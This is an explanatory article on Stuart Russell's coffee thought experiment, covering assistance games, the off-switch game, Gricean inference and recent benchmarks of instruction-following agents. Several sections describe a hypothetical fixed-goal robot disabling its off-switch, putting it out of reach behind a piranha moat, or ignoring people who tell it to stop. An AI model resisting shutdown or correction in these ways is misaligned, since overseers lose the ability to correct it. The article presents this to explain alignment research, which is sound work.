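# Russell's coffee example: a request as evidence of what someone wants

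## What Russell wrote, and the versions of the story

Russell's coffee example is a thought experiment about how a machine should understand an instruction. It comes from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about keeping control of artificial intelligence (AI) that becomes more capable than people. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The example has two characters, a woman named Harriet and her robot, Robbie. It appears in chapter 8, "Provably Beneficial AI," on pages 203 to 205 of the American first edition from Viking.

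Harriet has stopped at a gas station in the middle of the desert, and she sends Robbie to fetch coffee. The station has none, so Robbie sets off at three miles per hour for the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee. Harriet has waited patiently, while the station's owner kept her supplied with iced tea and Coca-Cola.

Russell presents the trek as a product of the traditional design, not a malfunction. In that design, an order becomes the robot's goal, and any sequence of actions that ends with the human having a cup of coffee counts as a solution. The robot would typically also rank solutions, perhaps by time, distance, cost and the quality of the coffee. The ranking does not help in the desert, because it compares only plans that end in coffee. That excludes walking back to tell Harriet that there is none, which leaves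 Robbie with only the two-hundred-mile trip.

Russell writes that the command "is not a goal to be achieved at all costs." He takes it as Harriet's way of conveying some information about her preferences, with the intent of getting Robbie to do something. She would rather have coffee than no coffee, other things being equal. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Russell also draws information from the fact that she asked at all. Sending Robbie for coffee would make no sense if Harriet thought the nearest cup was far away or exorbitantly expensive, so Robbie can infer that she believes there is coffee nearby at a price she is willing to pay.

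Russell concludes from this that Robbie can buy coffee without asking Harriet if the price is one she could reasonably expect to pay. He thinks Robbie might reasonably go back and tell her, instead of pressing on, if the only coffee available is two hundred miles away or a cup costs twenty-two dollars, because either fact conflicts with what she evidently believed when she spoke. Russell sets no general limit on price or distance. What counts as reasonable depends on what Harriet could have expected where she gave the order.

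### The theory behind the passage

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the approach that sends Robbie across the desert, in which people build machines that optimise, give them an objective and let them run. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes several forms of it. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply a reward function, and the machine learns the behaviour expected to earn the most reward over time. In classical problem solving, they supply a goal and a measure of cost, and the machine finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal, as Robbie correctly does by crossing the desert.

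Russell thinks the problem is that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. On page 172 of *Human Compatible* he grants that the standard model worked well while machines were stupid and could affect little. Someone who put in the wrong objective could probably switch the machine off, fix the problem and try again. A more capable machine with a wider reach pursues the wrong objective more effectively, and resists correction. The essay traces the error to the definition of intelligence that AI researchers borrowed from humans. People count as intelligent when their actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines, which are not entitled to objectives of their own.

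Russell's alternative rests on three principles, which he sets out on page 173:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at the start about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

He intends these as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to follow.

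Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person ranks whole futures, taking in everything she cares about and not just a taste for coffee over tea. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a future life she might lead, and then saying which she prefers. Harriet's preferences cover the coffee, the money, the ten days at a gas station and a great deal that she has never put into words, some of which she may not know herself. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), a filmed interview, Russell gives the example of durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He has never tried it, so he cannot say how he ranks a future in which he eats it every day.

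In the same interview, Russell counts speaking, and even not speaking, as behaviour. Harriet's order, "Fetch me a cup of coffee!", is therefore behaviour too, and under the third principle Robbie can learn about her preferences from it, as he would from watching her choose between two pizzas.

The assistance game, first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, expresses these ideas mathematically. In economics, a game is any situation in which several parties make decisions that affect one another. The simplest assistance game has one human, one robot and a single payoff, the human's, which both try to maximise. Only the human knows how the payoff depends on what happens. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of preferences the human might have, and revises those probabilities as it watches what she does. The human knows the robot is there, and may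 choose her actions partly to teach it.

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides that predates the book, Russell (2019) works through a small example. Harriet values *p* paperclips and *s* staples at θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s* dollars, with θ = 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51. Robbie knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, and considers every value equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples or fifty of each.

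On her own, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.02. Robbie would take this as a sign that she much prefers staples and would make ninety, bringing the total to $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but Robbie infers that she is close to indifferent and makes fifty of each, bringing the total to $51.00. Her choice both produces something and informs Robbie, and the information is worth far more than what she makes. An order for coffee produces nothing by itself, so all its value to Harriet comes from what Robbie learns from it and then does.

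### The robot that cannot fetch coffee if it is dead

Russell tells another story about a robot and a cup of coffee that is easy to confuse with the coffee-request example. In it, the robot has an off-switch and the fixed goal of fetching coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Russell summarizes this as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 podcast interview, he insists that this involves no survival instinct and that staying switched on is a logical consequence of having a fixed objective.

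On pages 202 and 203 of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers a simple fix, credited to the logician Moshe Vardi, of giving the robot the goal of fetching the coffee without disabling its off-switch. Russell replies that a robot could obey this to the letter and still put the switch out of reach, for instance by surrounding it with a moat full of piranhas. He calls the general problem the loophole principle: if a machine is clever enough and has a reason to bring about some outcome, people will generally fail to write rules that prevent that outcome or something equivalent. He compares this to tax law, which legislators have tried for thousands of years to write without loopholes, while people who want to avoid tax still find them. His remedy is a machine that wants to defer to humans in the first place.

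One could try the same kind of repair on the desert robot, with a maximum distance and a maximum price. Those limits would have stopped Robbie's trek, but they cover only what somebody remembered to list. Russell describes a similar problem in his World Economic Forum interview, where he imagines asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds an efficient chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The humans add a clause about oxygen, and the next plan poisons the fish. After they add the fish, they still have to account for the seaweed.

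Harriet's order comes right after the loophole principle, on the same page, which may be one reason readers confuse the stories. A post on the forum LessWrong, *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, presents the off-switch story as the book's account of why even getting the coffee is tricky to program. The post describes that story fairly, but the story is about what a fixed goal leads to, and any errand could replace the coffee. In the desert passage, Russell takes up a question that remains after designers have given up fixed goals, which is how a machine should interpret the orders people will still give. He kept the topics on separate slides in 2019, one headed "Example: fetching the coffee" and the next "The off-switch problem".

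### Other tellings, and the George V

The 2019 slide on fetching coffee is an early, much simpler version of the passage on requests, without Harriet, the desert or the price. Russell uses it to answer the objection that a robot so unsure of what people want can't do anything useful. He answers that the instruction suggests coffee is worth more than the robot would otherwise have assumed, and that the robot's ignorance about everything else does no harm so long as it leaves everything else alone. The book adds the inference about what Harriet believes and the resulting advice on when to buy and when to report.

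In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell sets the example in a Starbucks. He says that asking a person for coffee does not make it their "life's mission", to the point where they should kill everybody else in the shop to get the cup before closing time. The killing is a comic illustration of a fixed goal and makes the same point as the disabled off-switch. He adds that the other things both people care about should also affect how the errand is done. This is closer to the desert passage, though he gives no advice here about prices or reporting back.

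Russell gives a closer parallel in another podcast interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, where he describes a passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport. Being at the airport is not the passenger's complete objective, or the driver could mow down pedestrians to get there sooner. Requests between people, he says, give some indication of preferences, and the listener interprets them against a shared background of other things that people care about. An AI system does not start with that background. The argument is the same as in the desert passage, and it shows why Russell thinks the literal reading of a request fails for machines even though the same words work well enough between people.

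In an interview about AI, Russell also told a version of the story set at the George V, a luxury hotel in Paris where coffee costs €13 a cup. He says it is reasonable there to come back and ask whether the person still wants it. This version does not appear in chapter 8 of the Viking edition, the 2019 slides, the World Economic Forum interview or the Aventine interview. The British text probably does not differ much from the American, because the 2023 Penguin reissue of *Human Compatible* starts chapters 7 and 9 on pages 171 and 211, just as the Viking edition does. The matching page numbers leave room for a changed sentence or two in chapter 8, but not for a substantial rewrite. The reissue's main addition is an afterword, starting on page 297, about developments between 2019 and 2023.

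The advice is the same as for the twenty-two-dollar cup at the gas station, but the case is less clear. A guest who knows what grand hotels charge may well expect to pay €13, in which case, by the book's reasoning, Robbie could buy the coffee and bring it up. Someone who walked in from the street may expect to pay much less and would want to hear the price first.

### Two misreadings

Russell has Robbie buy the coffee without checking with Harriet when the price is about what she would expect, as it will be on most days. In the Preposterous Universe interview, he likewise says that a machine stops asking permission once it knows what the answer will be. His model is Jeeves, the fictional manservant who often knows his employer's wishes better than the employer does. Russell doubts that a real machine would ever get close to such certainty about everything, since nobody has evidence about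 how people would feel about, say, a sky of a different colour.

The example also doesn't permit Robbie to ignore orders. Harriet's command is still a strong reason to fetch coffee in ordinary circumstances, even though it is not a goal to pursue "at all costs", and Robbie acts on it. Harriet can still send him after he reports that the nearest cup is two hundred miles away, so his report is not a refusal. Russell remarks that she may only need perking up, and might be as happy with tea or an energy drink, but he does not advise Robbie to bring her one instead. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he points out that the robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own, so it has no motive to shirk.

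The literal-minded robot is the one that ignores people. On page 175 of *Human Compatible*, Russell explains that a machine certain of its objective will disregard humans who scream at it to stop, because their words cannot change a goal it takes as settled. If Robbie were such a machine and Harriet called after him that iced tea would be fine, he would keep going.

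## What a request tells the robot

Robbie can take "Fetch me a cup of coffee!" as a goal, as a sign that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee when nothing else changes, or as something she would say only if she held certain beliefs about the coffee. These readings support quite different conclusions about what he should do.

### The order as a goal

Planning programs traditionally treat a goal, such as Harriet having coffee, as a condition that any state of the world either meets or fails. Russell's analysis of the order cites *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991), which identifies two gaps in this approach. A goal gives a program no basis for choosing among plans that all achieve it, and no guidance when no plan does. Programmers usually fill the first gap with an extra score for cost or speed, the kind of ranking that failed to help Robbie in the desert.

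Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. An analyst who judged the monkey only by its goal would still find nothing irrational in its behaviour, and would have to say the same of a robot that spends ten days on one cup of coffee.

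Wellman and Doyle propose to keep goals but define them in terms of preferences. Goals narrow a program's search and give it an easy test of when to stop, whereas weighing every consequence of every step takes a great deal of computation.

### All else equal

Their definition splits the description of each possible outcome into two parts. For Harriet's order, one part is whether she has coffee, and the other, *w*, is everything else, such as her money, her time and the weather. Coffee is a goal for her if, for every *w* where both outcomes are possible, she likes (coffee, *w*) at least as much as (no coffee, *w*). It is a strict goal if she also likes the coffee outcome more in at least one case. The idea comes from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Von Wright (1972), *The logic of preference reconsidered*, calls a preference between two states "holistic" when it holds between any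 two possible worlds that differ only in those states. He warned that such preferences do not combine into a single ranking of everything, and said that missing this had caused much confusion.

If a free pot of coffee is next to Robbie, he can pour Harriet a cup without knowing anything about her beyond her request. This is why Russell thinks a robot can be useful even when it is uncertain about what a person wants.

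Knowing that Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, all else equal, does not tell Robbie whether to buy it once it costs something. Suppose Harriet has €100 and a cup costs €4. Robbie has to compare coffee and €96 with no coffee and €100. These outcomes differ in two respects, so the all-else-equal preference does not rank them. Harriet would rather have coffee and €100 than no coffee and €100 whether she would gladly pay €20 for the cup or refuse to pay €1, so Robbie can't tell from this preference how much she would pay. Wellman and Doyle prove that preferences derived from goals alone compare only outcomes that match in everything the goals leave out, so they often fail to settle what to do. Achieving a goal can even leave someone worse off on balance because of what else changes. On a real errand something else nearly always changes, if only the time and the charge in Robbie's battery.

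*Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) separates "all other things being equal" from a looser reading, "all other things being normal", which allows for circumstances that defeat a preference. If Harriet prefers coffee when all else is normal, Robbie may pay an ordinary price and walk an ordinary distance, but a two-hundred-mile trip defeats the preference. This reading is much closer to what she means. But Robbie has to know what counts as normal for Harriet at this gas station, and he can't learn that from the word "coffee".

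### What her asking implies

Russell treats a person's request for coffee as evidence of what she wants. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, distinguishes what a speaker says from what she "implicates", or conveys beyond the literal meaning of her words. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker doesn't say why prison is worth mentioning, but the listener gathers that there was some reason, perhaps that the friend is the sort to be tempted.

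Grice explains such inferences by a cooperative principle, that people normally make the contribution the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The principle includes maxims of quantity (say as much as is needed and no more), quality (say what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). He framed these for exchanging information, but thought that was too narrow and wanted them to cover influencing what others do as well. He thought cooperation without words worked in much the same way. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

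An order fits this scheme. If Harriet knew that the nearest coffee was two hundred miles away and was being cooperative, she would say so, because Robbie would need to know where to go and why the trip was worth making. That she doesn't mention it supports Russell's inference that she expects to get coffee nearby at an acceptable price. She could cancel the part about price by adding, "I don't care what it costs."

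Robbie has learned what Harriet believes, but her belief may be false. A traveller who has just arrived at a gas station knows little about what it stocks, so her order is weak evidence that there is coffee. It is much better evidence of the kind of errand she had in mind. If the facts differ from what she believed, Robbie knows that her order was based on a mistake.

Robbie also can't tell from her words whether she wants coffee in particular or, as Russell suggests, only needs perking up. A devoted coffee drinker and someone who is merely sleepy would give the same order if both expected coffee to be available, so hearing the order doesn't change the relative odds of the two explanations. Robbie has to rely on what he already knew, such as whether she ever drinks tea.

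Wellman and Doyle describe a case with the same structure. A man prefers wearing a raincoat when he is out in the rain and prefers not wearing one otherwise, so neither wearing one nor going without is a goal for him, all else equal. One of their remedies is to look for a more fundamental goal, which for him is to be dry. Similarly, Harriet might want coffee in order to be alert.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists well-known difficulties with Grice's approach, including that the maxims predict implicatures nobody intends, can conflict with each other, and often don't determine exactly what a speaker conveyed. The last difficulty matters most for Robbie. He can infer that Harriet expects an acceptable price, but he needs probabilities to estimate what that price is and how much more she would pay if she had to.

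### A worked example

Russell gives no figures for what the coffee is worth, so the ones here are illustrative. Robbie starts with a uniform prior, in which the most Harriet would pay for a cup is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €20, with an average of €10. Robbie knows that she expects to pay €4. She asks for coffee only if it is worth more than that to her, and in this case she does ask.

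Robbie applies Bayes' rule. He multiplies the prior probability of each value by the chance that Harriet would have asked if that were the true value, then rescales the results to add up to one. That chance is zero for values up to €4 and one for values above €4. The values above €4 held 80% of the prior probability, so he divides by 0.8. His posterior is uniform from €4 to €20, with a mean of €12.

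From the order, Robbie can therefore rule out only that Harriet is indifferent to coffee or nearly so. He still considers €5 and €19 equally likely. Her direct command has raised the chance that a cup is worth more than €12 to her only from 40% to 50%. He would have learned more if she had been free to ask and had not done so, because he would then have put the value between €0 and €4, with a mean of €2.

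How much Robbie learns also depends on the price Harriet had in mind. If she expected to pay €10 and asked anyway, his posterior would run from €10 to €20, with a mean of €15. The same request is stronger evidence of wanting coffee where everyone knows that coffee is expensive.

The sharp cut-off at €4 is a simplification, because people sometimes ask for things on a whim. If Harriet asked one time in ten when the coffee was worth less than €4 to her, Robbie would assign a probability of about 2% to those low values instead of zero.

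### The paperclip game

The calculation assumes that Harriet's rule for asking is fixed. But she knows that Robbie will draw conclusions from what she does, and she may choose her behaviour accordingly. Russell shows what happens then with the game of paperclips and staples, called the paperclip game in the book. The rules are the same as in the slides, but in the book Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55.

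What Robbie should conclude from her choice depends on how she chooses, and how she should choose depends on what he will conclude. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing theirs alone. In a note to the chapter, Russell finds one by improving each player's strategy in turn:

1. Harriet starts by doing what she would do on her own. She makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if she is exactly indifferent.
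2. Robbie works out his best reply. If he sees two paperclips, he infers that a paperclip is worth between 50 cents and a dollar to her, 75 cents on average, and makes ninety more. If he sees two staples, he makes ninety staples. If he sees one of each, he makes fifty of each.
3. Harriet reconsiders. One of each now leads to 51 of both, worth $51 whatever her exact values. Two staples lead to 92 staples, which are worth more than $51 only if she values a staple above 55.4 cents, and so a paperclip below 44.6. By the same reasoning, two paperclips are best only if she values a paperclip above 55.4 cents. Anywhere in between, she does best with one of each.
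4. Robbie reconsiders and finds that his replies are still the best ones, so the process stops.

If Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents, she falls just inside the middle band and makes one of each, as she does at 49 cents in the slides. One paperclip and one staple now mean "I am close to indifferent", though the objects don't have that meaning on their own. Russell calls the result a code, or even a language. Robbie learns enough to act as he would if he knew her exact values, though he never learns them.

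A backwards code would also be an equilibrium, although Russell writes that this equilibrium is the only one. If Harriet made two paperclips whenever she wanted staples, and Robbie responded by making ninety staples, neither could do better by switching alone. Russell's procedure finds the natural code because it starts from what Harriet would do with nobody watching. English speakers have a similar starting point, since "coffee" already means coffee and the listener only has to work out the unspoken part of the order.

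### How people phrase orders

Outside thought experiments, people often make requests without using a command. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, asked 49 people to give orders to a small wheeled robot, which a researcher in a nearby room secretly controlled. Some participants ordered a three-course meal in a pretend restaurant, while others told the robot which towers of cans to knock down. For half of the participants, the robot accepted indirect requests such as "Could I get a coke?" For the rest, it took such requests literally, answering "Yes, that is permissible" and waiting for a direct command.

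Of the 295 utterances that concerned the task, 52% were indirect. The average share was 75% in the restaurant setting and 16% in the setting with cans. People facing the literal robot needed a median of six utterances to finish, compared with four for the others. One participant tried more than ten times to get a glass of water. When the participant said "I would like to have one water", the robot thanked them for an interesting fact. "My order is water" finally worked, and the participant used the same wording to order the cake and the noodles.

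The experiment was small and the encounters were short. Williams and colleagues suspect that people might have used direct commands if they had known from the start that the robot needed them. Even so, a robot in a café that responds only to direct commands will miss many orders, and it has to recognise a request before it can reason about prices.

Commercial assistants could already manage some of this in 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *How Not to Order Water from a Robot Waiter* reports that Google Assistant counted when asked "Can you count to 10?" When asked the same question about 1,000, it replied that this would take a very long time and suggested a smaller number. Russell wants Robbie to treat the two-hundred-mile trip in roughly the same way. The assistant may have followed a script, though, and Russell expects scripts to cover only a few common cases.

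### Programs that interpret instructions

A more general method is to have the robot reason about the plan behind a person's words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that does this. CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal, makes a plan for both herself and the robot, and mentions only a few important steps aloud. For each possible goal, it computes such plans and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's words would be under them. It combines this estimate with what it has seen her do to update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. It does not count its own past actions as evidence, because otherwise a robot that had so far stood still might conclude that the person wanted something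 she could get without help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid of locked doors, coloured keys and gems, and on 25 in a simulated household. In one grid problem, the player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In one household problem, a person sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out that she wants three of each.

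On the grid problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for one hundred human participants who judged the same problems. The average was 0.55 for a version of CLIPS that ignored the person's actions, 0.31 for a version that ignored her words, and 0.29 for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could process images. About 97% of the helpful actions CLIPS chose were correct, compared with 65% for the better of two programs that took instructions literally. In the household setting, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, still much higher than the versions that ignored actions or words.

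These results support the claim that words and context together reveal more than either alone, but they do not cover the desert example. CLIPS assumes that the person plans with a correct map, so it cannot represent the possibility that Harriet asks for coffee because she is wrong about where it is. It also cannot ask questions, and it checks every possible goal one by one, which is feasible for four gems but not for everything a person might want.

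CLIPS avoids most of the circular reasoning of the paperclip game by assuming that people simply plan together. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) addresses this reasoning directly and shows that in some games one round of it is enough. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants either a squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places a block at the side.

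A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the squat shape would then certainly put her block at the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time, since either order of building works. If the robot's prior for the squat shape is *b*, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below one third, the posterior is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. The person cannot prevent this, because putting her block on top would be even stronger evidence for the tall shape.

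The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose assumes instead that she chose her move knowing that a robot would interpret it. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have made that unmistakable by putting a block on top. She didn't, so the robot infers that she wants the squat shape. Russell reasons the same way when he counts the fact that Harriet "didn't say anything else" as part of what she conveys.

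Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the person's payoff. The paperclip game meets neither condition. Many different values lead Harriet to make two staples, and a Harriet who values paperclips at 45 cents gives up ten cents of her own output to be understood. Speech takes less effort and is more varied, so orders may come closer to meeting the conditions. The proof also assumes an almost perfectly rational person, and the researchers checked it by calculation on the blocks game, not with human players.

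The method is risky when the person is not signalling. Suppose she wants the squat shape in 20% of games and places her blocks as if she were alone. The literal robot builds the wrong shape every time she wants the squat one, so it fails in 20% of games. The pragmatic robot gets all of those games right, but it fails whenever she wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, which is 40% of games. If she chooses her moves as signals, the pragmatic robot makes no errors and the literal robot still fails in 20% of games.

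Current language models have a similar problem with speakers who mean exactly what they say. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on building instructions that left out details. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, expected her listener to fill the gaps from context, and GPT did so in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. With another speaker, Literal Lisa, contextual guesses were often wrong, and the models received feedback saying so. GPT still made the contextual choice 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, while Claude stayed at 92.4%. All the models reported less certainty about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, so they detected the difference between the speakers better than they adapted to it.

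## When to go ahead and when to ask

Robbie's uncertainty about what Harriet wants gives him a reason to check with her, because her answer can stop him from doing something she would dislike. Russell measures the strength of that reason with a small model, the off-switch game, which he and his colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016).

### Booking a hotel

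In the *Human Compatible* version, Robbie is Harriet's personal assistant and is considering booking her into an expensive hotel. He doesn't know how much she would enjoy it or mind the price. He considers every net value to her from −40 to +60 equally likely, which gives an average of +10. He can book at once, drop the plan (worth 0), or explain the plan and wait while Harriet decides whether to switch him off.

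If he waits, there is a 40% chance that she switches him off because the hotel is worth less than nothing to her, and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that she likes the plan and lets him go ahead, and the hotel is then worth +30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18, compared with +10 for booking at once.

Waiting leads to one of the same two outcomes Robbie could have chosen himself, a booking or no booking. Waiting is worth more because Harriet knows which is better for her. The gain of 8 equals the expected loss that waiting avoids, a 40% chance of a bad booking with an average loss of 20.

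The same reasoning works for any plan and any prior. If *U* is the plan's value to Harriet and E stands for the average over Robbie's beliefs, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting. Harriet blocks the plan whenever *U* is negative, so each negative value in the average becomes zero and the positive values are unchanged. The right side is the value of acting at once or giving up, whichever is better. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever Robbie thinks the plan might help Harriet and might also hurt her. Russell notes that this is a version of a well-known theorem about the value of information, which is how much learning something before a decision is expected to improve the outcome. By this theorem, free information never has a negative expected value for someone who decides rationally.

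The proof assumes that Harriet decides correctly, that nothing is lost by waiting, and that Robbie understands her decision depends on what the plan is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that Robbie gains nothing by waiting if he treats her as a random part of the environment. Her pressing the switch then gives him no information about the plan, so waiting just leaves the choice between acting and stopping to chance, which can't be better than choosing the better option himself.

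### Buying the coffee

After Harriet's order, Robbie believes a cup is worth between €4 and €20 to her, with every value equally likely. He has reached the counter and seen the price. He can buy the coffee, give up, which is worth €0, or go back and ask. The table shows what buying and asking are worth in euros, without subtracting anything for interrupting her.

| Price | Buy at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
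|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 7.00 | 7.03 | 0.03 |
| €8 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| €12 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| €13 | −1.00 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| €16 | −4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| €22 | −10.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At €5, Robbie would regret buying the coffee only if it is worth less than that to her. The chance of that is one in sixteen, and the average loss would then be 50 cents, so asking first gains him about three cents on average. Almost any inconvenience from interrupting her outweighs that gain, so he should buy the coffee.

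At €13, buying loses a euro on average. But there is a 44% chance that Harriet would still want the cup, and it would then be worth €3.50 more to her than it costs. Asking is therefore worth about €1.53, so Robbie should ask unless Harriet would pay more than that to avoid being interrupted.

Robbie would have less reason to ask if Harriet had expected to pay €10, which would put the coffee's worth between €10 and €20. Buying at €13 would then be worth €2.00 and asking first would be worth €2.45. The 45-cent gain would no longer justify an interruption that costs 50 cents.

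At €22, the coffee costs more than Robbie thinks it could be worth to anyone in Harriet's position, so under the model he should never buy it and has no reason to ask. Russell would still have him report back, because Harriet has other options once she knows the facts. The model leaves those options out, since its only outcomes are coffee and no coffee. Suppose the station also sells tea for €3, and Robbie thinks it equally likely that tea is worth €8 to her or nothing. Buying tea without asking would gain her €1.00 on average, while asking first would gain her €2.50.

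She might also decide to drive on, or tell Robbie about a café that he doesn't know. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked a fact that she had. The €20 ceiling is also Robbie's own assumption, and Harriet may be tired enough to pay more. In the desert, Robbie should clearly report back first, because walking back to her takes a few minutes and fetching the coffee takes ten days.

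### Interruptions and mistakes

Russell takes into account that questions take up Harriet's time. If each interruption costs her the equivalent of 50 cents, Robbie should buy without asking below €8, ask between €8 and €16, and give up above €16 unless she might want something else. If an interruption costs more than €2, he should never ask about the price. He would then buy a cup at €11 despite a 44% chance that it isn't worth that much to her. Russell accepts this, saying that if Harriet is grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised if Robbie occasionally does things she doesn't like.

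The other complication is that Harriet may decide badly. Suppose she gives the wrong answer about the hotel in a fixed share of cases, whatever is at stake. Waiting is still better than booking at once if she errs less than about 31% of the time. The limit is about 38% for the €13 coffee, but under half a percent for the €5 coffee, because Robbie has so little to gain from her answer that even rare errors cancel the gain.

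Real people probably make mistakes less often when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having Harriet approve a plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the plan's value to her and a larger β makes her less reliable. With β at 10, she would approve a hotel worth −40 to her about 2% of the time and one worth −5 about 38% of the time. In this model, Robbie's reason to defer grows with his own uncertainty and shrinks as she becomes less reliable. If he is completely certain of her preferences, he acts alone whenever there is any chance that she will make a harmful mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot first learns from what the human communicates. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

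A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not let a naughty two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. In the coffee example, Harriet is an adult choosing her own drink, so Robbie has little reason to think he knows better. But in the model, his deference depends on his estimate of her competence, so he will consult her too little if he underestimates her.

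### An assistant that learns from corrections

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see a blueprint of the finished house. They share a score, which rises by a point for each correct change to a block and falls by a point for each wrong one.

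A standard learning algorithm did badly at this. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, uses those estimates to plan.

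With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. The researchers then had people build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with each AI assistant, and with a human expert, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

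The participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself. This supports Russell's claim that a robot can be useful while it is still unsure what someone wants. The result is weaker evidence about asking, because the assistant can't put a question into words. It acts on its best guess and lets the person correct it, which works well when a mistake loses one point and takes a moment to undo, but a robot that has already paid €22 for coffee can't fix the error so easily.

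Laidlaw and colleagues want to train language models in a similar way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for individual responses that people rate highly. They argue that this discourages the model from asking clarifying questions, because people seldom rate a question as highly as an answer.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

Language-model agents now use software tools to run errands much like Robbie's. Several groups have tested whether agents notice when an instruction leaves out something they need. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent usually discovers a gap only after it has started work, as Robbie learns the price only at the counter. It can then question a simulated person, who answers only questions about the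 gaps.

With complete instructions, the four models they tested solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks, given three attempts at each. When the models had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved between 1% and 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it resolved 61% of the gaps and its success rate fell from 91% to 39%. GPT-5.4 resolved 23% of them and fell from 86% to 17%. The researchers made the test hard on purpose. They kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve by guessing, and one unresolved gap is enough to fail. The test measures how well agents recognise that they need help, and it doesn't show how often they need it in ordinary work.

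Asking helped more in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on tasks with one or two pieces of information removed. On one set of tasks that used many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47% of the time without a user to consult and 78% with one. GPT-5.2 rose from 42% to 74%, but it asked questions in 97% of its trials and gained less per question than the other models. Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on the coding tasks.

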